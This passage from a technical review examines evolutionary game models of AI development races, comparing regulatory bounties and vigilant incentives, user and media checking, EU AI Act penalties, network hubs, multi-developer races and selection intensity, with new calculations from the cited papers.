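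The vigilant incentive rewards high-quality regulators in this situation. A low-quality regulator loses its payment because its conditional firms work unsafely, while a high-quality regulator keeps its payment of 2 and spends 1 on quality. The payment, g, only has to exceed the extra cost of quality, which is 1.

Bova and colleagues use g = 1.2, which is too low to show this process. Even if every firm were unsafe, a high-quality regulator would expect only 0.72 in bounties for an outlay of 1, so the bounty fails before firms have adapted. Firms' adaptation becomes the reason for the failure only when g exceeds 1.67.

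The table below gives new calculations of how much of the time firms work safely, with 50 firms and 50 regulators. Firms have the selection intensity that Bova and colleagues use, β = 0.02, and regulators have β = 1:

| Payment | Safe with bounty | Safe with vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1.2 | under 0.1% | 61% |
| g = 2 | 5% | 66% |

With a bounty of 2, the population is in a state with conditional firms and low-quality regulators about 80 percent of the time. Every firm in that state would work safely if its regulator made an effort.

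The contrast depends on how strongly regulators respond to their payoffs. If they also have β = 0.02, the value that Bova and colleagues give, firms are safe 31 percent of the time with a bounty of 1.2 and 46 percent with a vigilant payment of the same size. At this value, a loss of 1 has little effect on a regulator's choice. A single high-quality regulator takes over a low-quality population with probability 1.2 percent, compared with 2 percent if regulators copied at random. Bova and colleagues report that regulators are extremely unlikely to leave the low-quality state under a bounty. That result would require regulators to respond more strongly to payoffs than they do at β = 0.02.

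Even with the vigilant incentive, firms are still unsafe about a third of the time. Under good regulators, conditional and always-safe firms earn the same, so the population can drift towards always-safe firms. Regulators can then cut their costs and still receive the payment, and unsafe firms return. In the model of peer sanctions, the same drift occurs between punishers and always-safe developers.

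Bova and colleagues also object to bounties for reasons outside the model. A regulator that earns money only from violations may exaggerate or invent them. It also becomes an adversary of the firms, although many of the people who care most about AI safety work there.

### How good should a regulator be?

If only firms' earnings count, catching more unsafe firms isn't always better. In new calculations for a speed advantage of 1.5, a regulator has to catch at least 42 percent of unsafe firms for safety to prevail at a disaster risk of 0.6. At a detection rate of about 65 percent, safety prevails at exactly the risks where it earns firms more. Above about 77 percent, it prevails even when there is no risk. Bova and colleagues likewise find that a detection rate near 60 percent works best across different speeds.

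The payment can also be too large. A vigilant incentive above 2.78 makes high-quality regulation profitable even when every firm ignores the regulator. At a disaster risk of 0.1, where unsafe work is better for firms, high-quality regulators would slow down the firms they caught without making firms safe, cutting the average payoff from 67.5 to 49.2.

Bova and colleagues find that a government agency with a constant detection rate of 0.6 deters all unsafe work in the dilemma zone, which a regulatory market doesn't, but causes far more over-regulation outside it. Private regulators over-regulate less there because the government stops paying them where they can't deter firms, so they stop investing. However, the comparison assumes that the agency could never decide to leave low-risk projects alone.

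How much this matters depends on how large one believes the risk is. Bova and colleagues imagine large language models with a disaster risk of around 50 percent and a fourfold speed gain from skipping precautions. The dilemma zone then begins at a risk of 75 percent, so regulation would mostly hold back work that is profitable for the firms. If harm to outsiders were also counted, and amounted to 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology early, a regulatory market would improve welfare in many more cases and over-regulation would matter less.

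The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering violations that its regulators miss, which it always does in the model. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed violation with probability q. A low-quality regulator with conditional firms then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and high quality is more profitable only if the payment, g, is greater than 1/q. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than five out of six missed violations, and with a payment of 2, more than half. It could discover fewer if it paid more, but a higher payment brings back over-regulation. Bova and colleagues accept that a regulatory market can't replace the government's own monitoring.

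The paper's model leaves out collusion. A firm that stands to win a large prize could offer its regulator more for a favourable report than the government pays for an honest one. According to the paper, collusion would probably be harder with many private regulators than with one agency, but the model doesn't test this.

### Users who trust the regulator

Governments also want people to use safe AI and avoid unsafe AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Developers in this model do not race each other. In each game, one user decides whether to adopt one developer's system, under one regulator.

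A user gains 4 from a safe system and 4ε from an unsafe one. The number ε is the share of the benefit that is left when the system is unsafe, and it is negative if the system does more harm than good. The developer earns 4 when the user adopts, pays 0.5 for safety, and loses 1.5 if an effective regulator catches it working unsafely. The regulator receives 4 in funding when the user adopts, for example from taxes on sales. Effective regulation costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

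| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Effective | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Ineffective | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Effective | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Ineffective | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, safety still costs the developer 0.5 and effective regulation still costs the regulator 0.5.

Whatever users and developers do, the regulator earns more by being ineffective. Effective regulation therefore disappears, and developers become unsafe. Users keep adopting AI systems if unsafe ones are still somewhat useful to them, and stop if unsafe ones harm them. Raising the penalty for developers makes no difference because no regulator enforces it.

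Alalawi and colleagues first let governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This reward is another bounty, and it loses its effect in the same way. Suppose all users adopt and the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing. Regulators then do better by being effective only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, because they need enough unsafe developers to catch. Developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators are effective. The populations therefore cycle, as developers become safe, regulators become ineffective, developers become unsafe and regulators become effective again. On average over the cycle, two thirds of developers are safe, according to a new calculation from the equations.

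Whether users tolerate this depends on how harmful unsafe systems are. For the same values, if all users trust at the start, they keep trusting as long as ε is above −2, because the gains from safe systems outweigh the losses from unsafe ones over the cycle. But if ε is negative, trust can't begin to spread when no users trust and no systems are safe. In simulations with 100 players in each population and rare mutation, Alalawi and colleagues find no trust at all when ε is negative.

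**Conditional trust.** In the next version of the model, users can see regulators' records and adopt a system only if its regulator is effective. An ineffective regulator loses its funding of 4, so when developers are safe it earns nothing, while an effective one earns 3.5. Unlike the bounty, this incentive remains once developers comply. In the simulations, it produces trust, effective regulation and safe development whether or not unsafe systems harm users, and with any reward for catching unsafe developers, including none.

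It is also easier to start, because conditional users don't adopt AI where regulation is ineffective. They therefore get the same payoff as users who never trust, and their number can grow by chance. Once about one user in seven trusts conditionally, regulators do better by regulating effectively, even if every developer is still unsafe and the government offers no reward.

These results require regulation to be cheap. When it costs 5 instead of 0.5, an effective regulator spends more than the 4 it gets in funding. Trust, regulation and safety then never emerge if unsafe systems are harmful. If unsafe systems are still useful, conditional trust leaves users worse off, because they wait for regulators who rarely appear and miss out on products that would have helped them. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, since testing it takes expensive hardware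 and staff that AI companies also want to hire. They suggest that governments build their own capacity to test AI and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

The model does not include users who trust unconditionally in the same population as users who trust conditionally. If it did, both kinds would earn the same while all regulators were effective, and users could drift into trusting unconditionally. If following regulators' records took some effort, users who trust unconditionally would earn more.

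### Users who stop checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model that effort directly. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds, and trust means checking the developer less often. Users have five strategies:

- They always adopt the system and never check it.
- They never adopt it.
- They adopt it in the first round, check every round, and go on adopting it only if it was safe in the previous round.
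- They do the same, but after three safe rounds in a row they relax and check only a quarter of the time.
- They do the same, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they give up on the system and check only a quarter of the time whether it has improved.

A safe system is worth 4 per round to the user, and an unsafe one is worth −0.8. The developer earns 4 per round of use and pays 0.5 per round for safety. This model includes the regulator only as a penalty for unsafe development, not as a player.

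If every user adopts without checking, developers stay safe only when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from such a user and a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks drops an unsafe developer after one round, so that developer averages only 0.39 per round over the ten rounds. A new calculation from these payoffs shows that if everybody else adopts blindly, about 11 percent of users have to check before safe developers earn more than unsafe ones, so a minority of careful users can protect the rest.

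That minority is hard to maintain. If checking lowers a user's payoff by 1 per round and developers are safe, a user who always checks gets 3, one who relaxes after three safe rounds gets about 3.5, and one who never checks gets 4. Users copy whoever does best, so they stop checking, and developers can then drop their precautions.

Bashir and colleagues followed this process from equal numbers of each strategy, with a penalty of 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, then developers became unsafe, and finally users abandoned the technology.

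Developers stayed safe at higher checking costs when each player learned from its own results instead of copying others. When players in a simulation tried a random strategy 1 percent of the time, developers turned unsafe only as the cost of checking approached 2. When players did so 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe at that cost. Trying random strategies keeps some players checking even when they would earn more by not checking.

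Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both cheap checking and a penalty larger than the cost of safety. In their model, though, a large enough penalty is enough on its own, because it applies to unsafe developers in every round of use, whether or not anyone has caught them. If the authorities caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to exceed four times the cost of safety. The model also assumes that users who check a system learn immediately whether it was safe, which is reasonable for a chatbot's wrong answers but much less so for a rare disaster.

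### Can journalists do the checking?

Users could leave the checking to others, such as the media. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether the media could keep developers acting safely without formal regulation. They give the example of Google's AI search summaries, one of which advised adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice spread through social media and then the press, and Google changed the feature.

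In their model, users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a careful news source for a fee, or follow a free one that is right only half the time. The careful source identifies a developer correctly with probability q. A user who follows it therefore buys from a safe developer with probability q and from an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, and a developer gains by being safe when

(share of users who follow the careful source) × (2q − 1) × (value of a sale) > (extra cost of safety).

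If a sale is worth 4 and safety costs 0.5, as in the models of users above, the source must be right more than 56 percent of the time when every user follows it, and more than 81 percent of the time when only one user in five does.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that safe development and adoption break down when reports are too unreliable, when they cost users too much, or when safety is too expensive. As either cost rises, the reports have to be more accurate. The payoffs have the same weakness as the trust game. Once all developers are safe, a user who adopts everything avoids the fee and never misses a good product because of a mistaken report, so users have less reason to pay for the journalism that deters unsafe development.

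Journalists may also prefer to save the effort. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, make commentators a fourth population next to users, developers and regulators. Commentators gain a reputation from correct recommendations and lose it from wrong ones, and they can either investigate or guess. From their payoffs, investigating pays when

(cost of investigating) < (share of users who listen) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong).

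If guesses are wrong half the time, and a commentator gains as much from being right as they lose from being wrong, an investigation is worth as much as that gain when every user listens, and half as much when only half of them do. If nobody listens, commentators have no reason to investigate, and without investigations users have less reason to listen.

Commentators in this model can investigate either developers or regulators. With the values Alalawi and colleagues use, a safe developer earns 3.5 if users follow an accurate report. An unsafe developer sells nothing if the report is about developers. If the report is about regulators, users also buy from unsafe developers as long as the regulator is effective, and an unsafe developer earns 2.5 after its penalty. Reports on developers therefore give a stronger incentive to be safe, and they work without a regulator. But they are realistic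 only if a journalist can find out how a company tests its models, which may be harder than finding out whether an agency carries out inspections.

Another model, *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), follows AI firms, users and government regulators from 64 starting mixtures of strategies. With weak incentives, all 64 end without cooperation. High rewards combined with severe punishment lead to a state in which regulators regulate, firms produce accurate information and users rely on it.

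### What the EU's penalties would do in these models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains incentives for both developers and those who check them. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the models of users and regulators, a penalty works if the expected fine exceeds what the developer saves by being unsafe. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million. If the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying, it expects to lose at most €60 million, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it from skipping precautions that cost more.

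A race requires much larger fines. At a disaster risk of 0.6, safe work prevailed only when unsafe developers paid fines of just over 20 per round, or about 13 percent of the prize over a 67-round race. A single fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover would reach that level only if the fine were certain and turnover were about four and a half times the prize.

Article 93 may therefore matter more in a race. It lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Like the slowdown in Bova and colleagues' game model, these measures affect who wins, so a company can't simply win and accept the penalty.

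The Act also relies on private checkers. For some high-risk AI systems, Article 43 requires an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved and the developer pays. Its fee doesn't depend on finding a violation, and under Article 36 the authority can suspend or withdraw its approval if the body neglects its duties. This resembles a vigilant incentive, except that the money comes from the company under assessment, which can take its business to a more lenient body next time. The threat of losing approval therefore has to outweigh the body's wish to keep the customer.

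## Does it matter who competes with whom?

In the race models so far, any developer can race or copy any other, but real companies have particular rivals. A large company may compete in dozens of markets and a start-up in only one or two. Cimpeanu and colleagues, in their paper on heterogeneous settings, place the race on a network to test whether these differences change which behaviour spreads.

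Each link in the network joins two developers that race each other. A developer runs a separate race against each of its neighbours, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up its payoffs. From time to time it compares its total with that of a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy.

### Four networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues compare four networks:

- **Well-mixed population:** 100 developers, each with a link to every other.
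- **Square lattice:** 1,024 developers on a 32-by-32 grid. Each has links to the four next to it, and the grid wraps around so that nobody sits at an edge.
- **Scale-free network with low clustering:** 1,000 developers with four links each on average. The network grows by one developer at a time, and each newcomer links to two others, usually ones that already have many links.
- **Scale-free network with high clustering:** the same size and average, but each newcomer links to two developers that are already neighbours, which creates a triangle.

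In a scale-free network, most developers have very few links and a handful have many. Cimpeanu and colleagues define a **hub** as a developer with at least a third as many links as the best-connected one. **Clustering** measures how often two neighbours of the same developer are linked to each other.

Each developer starts with one of two strategies, always safe (AS) or always unsafe (AU), chosen at random. The selection intensity is β = 1, so with payoffs of this size a developer is almost certain to copy a richer neighbour. For each type of scale-free network, Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks and ran the simulation 25 times on each. There is no mutation, so the results show where a random mix of strategies ends up.

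### What the networks change

The lattice gives almost the same results as the well-mixed population. Safe work is slightly more common just below the risk at which it would prevail anyway, and giving each developer eight neighbours makes little difference. Safe developers on a lattice can form blocks in which they mostly meet each other, but a lone unsafe developer also takes the prize from the same neighbours that compare themselves with it. In a new calculation from the usual payoffs, the unsafe developer earns more than those neighbours at any disaster risk below about 0.75, compared with 0.67 in a large well-mixed population.

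Scale-free networks make a much bigger difference. In short races they reduce unsafe work in much of the dilemma zone, especially when clustering is high. The improvement is greatest at high risks, such as p_r = 0.65 or 0.78, where the hubs lead the change to safe work. At the low-risk end of the zone the networks don't help, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still see a need for regulation.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, describe how hubs spread cooperation. A hub collects payoffs from so many neighbours that it earns more than they do, whether it cooperates or not, so they copy it. This copying benefits a cooperating hub, because its neighbours now cooperate too, but a defecting hub runs out of neighbours to exploit. When a defecting hub meets a cooperating one, it therefore copies the cooperator, and its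 own followers soon do the same.

The payoffs of the AI race suggest the same process. At p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with only safe neighbours earns 51 per link, and an unsafe hub with only unsafe neighbours earns 38.5. The safe hub earns more at any risk above 0.34, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. But an unsafe hub's earnings rise if some of its neighbours are safe, because it can beat them. At p_r = 0.4, it earns more than an equally well-connected safe hub if 11 percent of its neighbours are safe. The share it needs rises to a third at 0.5 and 91 percent at 0.65, which may be why hubs help most when the risk is high.

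Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that uneven networks turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem for the population as a whole. In the AI race, a network with hubs may make it easier for safe work to spread, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Much depends on what the hubs do at the start.

In long races with frequent detection, developers in a well-mixed population work safely even at low risks where unsafe work would earn them more. In scale-free networks, some developers work unsafely at these risks, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators would have little need to encourage risk-taking. However, some unsafe work also survives at higher risks, where developers would earn more by being safe.

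The hubs' high total earnings probably explain this. Suppose outsiders detect unsafe work with probability 0.6 and the disaster risk is 0.3. A safe developer then earns more than an unsafe one against any rival. Yet an unsafe hub with 60 links earns at least 40 in total, while a developer with four links can earn no more than about 8. The small developer copies the hub's strategy, although the hub earns more because of its links and would earn even more if it worked safely.

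### Making the hubs permanently safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues also test what happens if some developers always work safely and never copy anyone. They assign this behavior to the best-connected developer first, then to the next best-connected, until it covers the top 10 percent.

In a short race at p_r = 0.5, unsafe work falls sharply as Cimpeanu and colleagues fix the hubs as safe, then more slowly as they move on to developers with fewer links, and then levels off. If they fix developers in reverse order, the initial sharp fall disappears. At p_r = 0.1, in the innovation zone, unsafe work declines much more gradually because most of the other developers remain unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the best-connected developers when nobody knows the risk. In a short race, this would do much good in the dilemma zone and little harm in the innovation zone.

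In another set of simulations, Cimpeanu and colleagues made only a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, probably just one or two developers in a network of this size, and unsafe work fell only slightly. This happened even though they gave these hubs either extra speed or a bonus of 10 million, a thousand times the prize, so that their neighbours would always imitate them. A hub's neighbours may copy it, but their other neighbours may still be earning more from unsafe work.

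The method also does not work without hubs. In a well-mixed population, which has none, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe has very little effect on the rest.

In a long race, by contrast, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub is usually enough to make the whole population safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues find this both at a risk of p_r = 0.3, where safe work earns developers more than unsafe work, and at p_r = 0.1, where it earns them less. In a new calculation for p_r = 0.1, the average payoff is about 13 percent lower when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe.

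A single hub can do this because the two strategies earn similar amounts per link in a long race. At p_r = 0.1, an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours earns about 1.15 per link and a safe hub with safe neighbours earns about 1. The safe hub therefore needs just over 15 percent more links to earn more in total. A regulator that made the largest company work safely could change the whole industry's behaviour, which could be beneficial or harmful.

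The model doesn't cover how a regulator would get a hub to accept this. In a short race at p_r = 0.5, a hub earns 0.6 from each unsafe neighbour if it works safely and 38.5 if it works unsafely. So a leading company would have good reason to resist a rule that applied only to leading companies, at least until its neighbours had started working safely too.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

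Nearly all of the benefit depends on developers comparing total payoffs rather than payoffs per link. Suppose a safe hub has 60 links, and one of its unsafe neighbours has four links, one to the hub and three to other unsafe developers. At p_r = 0.5, the neighbour earns 76.2 from the hub and 38.5 from each of the others, or 191.7 in total. The hub earns 51 from each safe neighbour and 0.6 from each unsafe one. It earns more than this neighbour in total if at least 4 of its 60 neighbours are safe, but it earns more per link only if at least 57 are.

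When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, scale-free networks give nearly the same results as well-mixed populations and lattices, with only a slight improvement in the dilemma zone. In one part of the long-race results, where safe work would have been better, scale-free networks produce more unsafe work than the other two.

Other research on cooperation finds the same dependence. Szolnoki and colleagues gradually change the payoff from a total to an average per link in a prisoner's dilemma on networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players. A defector earns b from a cooperator, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Cooperation dominates at every value of b between 1 and 2 when payoffs are totals, but it practically dies out above 1.2 when they are averages. It declines steadily as the payoff shifts from total to average.

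*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) examines an extreme case, a star in which one hub is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to the hub. The paper finds that the star favours cooperation if players add up their payoffs and the benefit of cooperating is more than three times its cost. If players average their payoffs, the star never favours cooperation, however large the benefit.

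Adding up payoffs makes sense if each link is a separate market with its own prize, and a company can enter another market without slowing its work in the others. A hub in the model runs 60 races at full speed. Real companies have limited staff and computing power, so a company in 60 races would probably be slower in each. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that dividing the total payoff by the number of links could represent the cost of maintaining them. A realistic payoff probably lies between the total and the average, so the results of Szolnoki and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit would remain.

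The choice between totals and averages also depends on what companies look at when they copy each other. Totals are the better measure if companies admire the largest company and adopt its methods, while averages are better if their investors compare returns on each dollar spent.

### Does the AI industry have hubs?

If six leading companies all race each other, each has five links and none is a hub. Adding up the payoffs from each race then multiplies every company's earnings by the same number, so none gains an advantage. This is a very small well-mixed population, and its small size makes the problem slightly worse. In a new calculation, safe work prevails above a risk of about 0.83 with six developers, compared with 0.78 with a hundred. The threshold is higher because a developer doesn't race itself, so when there are only a few safe developers, each has noticeably fewer safe rivals.

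The wider AI industry looks more uneven. A few large companies compete in many markets, and thousands of smaller ones compete in one or two. Cimpeanu and colleagues support their choice of networks with research showing that some firms and scientists have far more connections than others. But much of this research is about collaboration, which doesn't show who is racing whom. A small company that builds a product on a large company's model is that company's customer, and may not be racing it.

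Companies can also learn from firms they don't compete with. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues mention consortia in which AI laboratories share safety benchmarks, and joint efforts to find weaknesses in each other's systems. Safe practices could spread through such contacts without anyone having to win a race first. The model can't represent this because it uses the same links for racing and copying.

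The number of links matters, as well as how unevenly they are spread. Developers in the scale-free networks have only four links on average. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) finds that as players have more links, cooperation declines if they add up their payoffs and increases if they average them, so the difference between the two rules shrinks. In an industry where most companies compete with most others, hubs would probably matter less than they do in the AI race simulations.

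Experiments with people give another reason for doubt. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* describes experiments by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in which people played a prisoner's dilemma on lattices and on uneven networks. The uneven networks did not favour cooperation. The games were not AI races, but they tested the same idea, that a few well-connected players can lead the rest to cooperate.

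Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could make the network more uneven to reduce the pressure to race. This would make a few companies even more central, and the benefit nearly disappears under a different way of counting payoffs. More unevenness may not be better even when payoffs are summed. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, conclude that large networks need some unevenness for cooperation to do well, but a moderate amount is best.

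### Spending an incentive budget on a network

An outside body with a limited budget has to decide which developers to reward. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, studied this decision in a prisoner's dilemma on the same two types of scale-free network. Two cooperators earn 1 each from their link. A defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, which gets nothing, and two defectors also get nothing. The institution can add a fixed payment to a cooperator's total payoff in each generation, and it chooses whom to pay in one of three ways:

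| Scheme | Who receives the payment |
|---|---|
| **Population** | Every cooperator, as long as cooperators are no more common than a set limit |
| **Neighbourhood** | Cooperators whose share of cooperating neighbours is no higher than a set limit |
| **Influence** | Cooperators with more links than a set minimum |

The simulations had 5,000 players when everyone copied their highest-earning neighbour, and 2,000 when players used the Fermi rule with a random neighbour. Each setting ran 30 times on each of ten networks.

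On a network with low clustering, paying many cooperators a small amount can leave less cooperation than paying nobody. The payments sustain cooperators in neighbourhoods full of defectors, who exploit them. The defectors then earn enough that others copy them, and cooperation rises and falls in cycles while the institution keeps paying. In *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019) report that a larger payment to each cooperator can reduce cooperation on a scale-free network, but never does on a lattice or in a well-mixed population.

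High clustering makes it much easier for the institution to promote cooperation. When players copy their most successful neighbour, even tiny payments to the last few cooperators can restart cooperation and spread it to everyone. The 2019 study found that paying cooperators when they already made up more than half of the population raised the cost with little or no benefit. Paying too readily can cost thousands of times as much as waiting until cooperation is about to collapse.

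Under the Fermi rule, poorly chosen payments can also reduce cooperation on highly clustered networks, though the best schemes still cost at most a tenth as much there as on networks with low clustering. With high clustering, the neighbourhood scheme achieves the most cooperation at the lowest cost when its limit and payment are well chosen, but otherwise it does more damage than the other schemes. It also requires the institution to know how every player's neighbours behave, and the study leaves out the cost of collecting this information.

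When players copy their best neighbour, paying only hubs (the influence scheme) is safer because it never reduces cooperation. But it is expensive, because hubs already earn so much that only a very large payment makes a difference. Under the Fermi rule, the institution also has to pay players with few links. These results fit the simulations of the AI race, in which a huge bonus for one or two safe hubs achieved little.

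These findings apply only loosely to the race, because the institution pays rewards but never imposes sanctions, cooperation always benefits the group, and each player's payoff is again the sum over its links. They still give a reason against one plausible policy, a small subsidy for every company that works safely. In a short AI race, such a subsidy could keep safe companies in business while their unsafe rivals continue to win the prizes.

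The cheapest scheme may not be the best one either. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) define social welfare as the players' total payoff minus what the institution spends. On a lattice of 10,000 players, they found that the payment with the lowest total cost often differed from the one with the highest welfare, even when both produced about the same amount of cooperation. If each dollar spent is worth more than a dollar to the recipient, larger payments can raise welfare even after everyone cooperates.

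An institution could also pay players to enforce cooperation. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models four kinds of player on a lattice: cooperators, defectors, cooperators that punish defectors, and cooperators that reward other cooperators. Paying the punishers produced more cooperation than paying the rewarders, and paying ordinary cooperators as well brought no further gain. In the AI race, a subsidy for punishers alone could make up for what they lose by imposing sanctions. A subsidy for all safe developers would leave punishers at the same disadvantage to safe developers who never punish.

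## How much do the results depend on the parameters and the learning rule?

Every race so far has had only two developers, even when the developers are on a network. A company with 60 rivals competes in 60 separate races, each with its own prize. If the leading AI companies are all after the same prize, they are in one race, and a single unsafe company can beat all the safe ones.

### More than two developers

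In the supplement to *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues extend the game to N developers. The market and the prize stay the same size, and developers who finish together share the prize equally.

Suppose k of the N developers always play safe (AS) and the rest always play unsafe (AU). Leaving out market income, the payoffs per round are:

- **AS:** B/(NW) if all N developers are safe, and otherwise nothing.
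- **AU:** (1 − p_r)sB/[(N − k)W], because it shares the prize with the other unsafe developers.

To find out which strategy prevails in a large population, one adds up its payoffs over every possible mix in the group. AS gets a share of the prize in only one of them, so its total is B/(NW). AU may have the prize to itself or share it with up to N − 1 others, so its total is (1 − p_r)(sB/W)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). If H_N stands for the sum in the last bracket, AS prevails when

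p_r > 1 − 1/(N s H_N).

For two developers, H_N is 1.5, which gives the familiar 1 − 1/(3s). The table uses s = 1.5. Its third column, a new calculation, shows when a developer does better by staying safe if all its rivals are safe.

| Developers in the race | All-safe pays more than all-unsafe | Safety is the better reply to safe rivals | Safety prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above p_r = 0.33 | above 0.67 | above 0.78 |
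| 3 | above 0.33 | above 0.78 | above 0.88 |
| 5 | above 0.33 | above 0.87 | above 0.94 |
| 10 | above 0.33 | above 0.93 | above 0.98 |

The value of 0.94 for five developers matches the one in the supplement. The lower threshold does not change with the number of developers, because N developers split the prize N ways whether they are all safe or all unsafe. So as N grows, the dilemma zone expands into the compliance zone. Han and colleagues write that the compliance zone disappears, but by their formula it only shrinks towards zero.

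They also call their results robust to the number of developers. The same three zones do appear whatever the number, but the number affects which zone a particular race falls in. At a risk of 0.9, a two-developer race is in the compliance zone, and safe developers do better than unsafe ones once about 17 percent of the population is safe. A five-developer race at the same risk is in the dilemma zone, and about 88 percent have to be safe. In a population of only six companies that race each other in pairs, safety prevails above a risk of about 0.83. If all six compete for one prize, safety doesn't prevail at any risk, because the safe companies win nothing if even one company is unsafe.

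Real players may not respond to group size this way. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models in races of three to five did not become steadily less safe as the group grew.

Population size affects the results separately from the number of developers in each race. In two-developer races with a risk of 0.8, safety prevails in populations of 13 or more but not in smaller ones.

In a long race, extra developers also make safety less worthwhile, because each pays for its own precautions while the market stays the same size. With b = 4 and c = 1, five safe developers would each lose 0.2 per round, and Han and colleagues set b to 6 for their five-developer examples. With b = 6 and no detection, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the risk is above 0.33 with two developers, or above 0.83 with five.

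With either two or five developers, the conditionally safe strategy (CS) prevails over AU when the disaster risk is above 0.17. The range of risks in which regulators should supposedly encourage risk-taking therefore runs from 0.17 to 0.33 with two developers, and from 0.17 to 0.83 with five. But this range exists only because the payoff formula for conditional developers omits the disaster risk from their own unsafe rounds. If it were included, the two thresholds would coincide for any number of developers.

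### How strongly developers follow payoffs

The selection intensity, β, is 0.1 in the main results of *To regulate or not*, mostly 0.01 in the study of sanctions and rewards, and from 0.001 to 1 in the supplementary results.

A value of 0.01 sounds weak, and for a single decision it is. At p_r = 0.6, a lone safe developer in an unsafe population earns 0.6 while its rivals earn about 30.8. When it considers copying one of them, it does so 57 percent of the time, which is not much more than a coin toss. But a strategy needs many such decisions in its favour to take over a population of 100, and the small bias multiplies. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, write the ratio of the two takeover probabilities as

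ρ_AS/ρ_AU = e^(β[(a + b′ − c′ − d)Z/2 − a + d]),

where a and b′ are what AS earns against AS and AU, and c′ and d are what AU earns against AS and AU. Here these are 51, 0.6, 60.96 and 30.8, so the square bracket comes to −2,028. At β = 0.01 the ratio is about e^−20. A safe newcomer is then about 640 million times less likely to take over an unsafe population than an unsafe newcomer is to take over a safe one.

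The same formula shows how β affects the jump between unsafe and safe populations:

| β | Takeover ratio at p_r = 0.6 | Increase in risk that takes a population from 90% to 10% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | e^−2 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | e^−20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | e^−203 | 0.004 |
| 1 | e^−2,028 | 0.0004 |

When β is between 0.01 and 1, the predictions are nearly all-or-nothing, and β affects only how abrupt the change is. At 0.001, the change is so gradual that a population at a risk of 0.9 is still unsafe about a fifth of the time. Han and colleagues allow for this by saying that encouragement can be useful even in the compliance and innovation zones if developers don't copy the best behaviour often enough.

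The size of the prize has much the same effect. With a prize of 1,000 instead of 10,000, β = 0.1 gives a ratio of e^−21.

The selection intensity, β, never changes which of two strategies prevails, but it can when there are three. With the peer sanction that slowed both sides by 1, at a risk of 0.75, the population was unsafe 49 percent of the time at β = 0.01 and more than 99.9 percent of the time at β = 0.1. Any claim about how well peer sanctions work therefore depends on the value of β, which nobody knows. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise describes selection intensity as crucial for finding incentives that suit a population of AI agents. In such a population, selection intensity can also reflect how quickly users drop a system or developers replace it.

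The exact copying rule matters less, at least when there are only two strategies. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen prove that the test for which strategy is more common holds for a wide class of rules, provided that payoffs from different partners are added together and that copying depends only on the difference in payoff. The Fermi rule meets both conditions. The Moran process, a well-known alternative from biology in which players reproduce in proportion to fitness, meets them only when selection is weak.

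### An unsafe population can stay unsafe

Under these payoffs, unsafe work is the better reply to unsafe rivals at any risk up to 0.99, so an all-unsafe population is stable throughout nearly the whole compliance zone. A prediction of safe behaviour above a risk of 0.78 therefore doesn't imply that developers would give up unsafe work once the risk passed that level.

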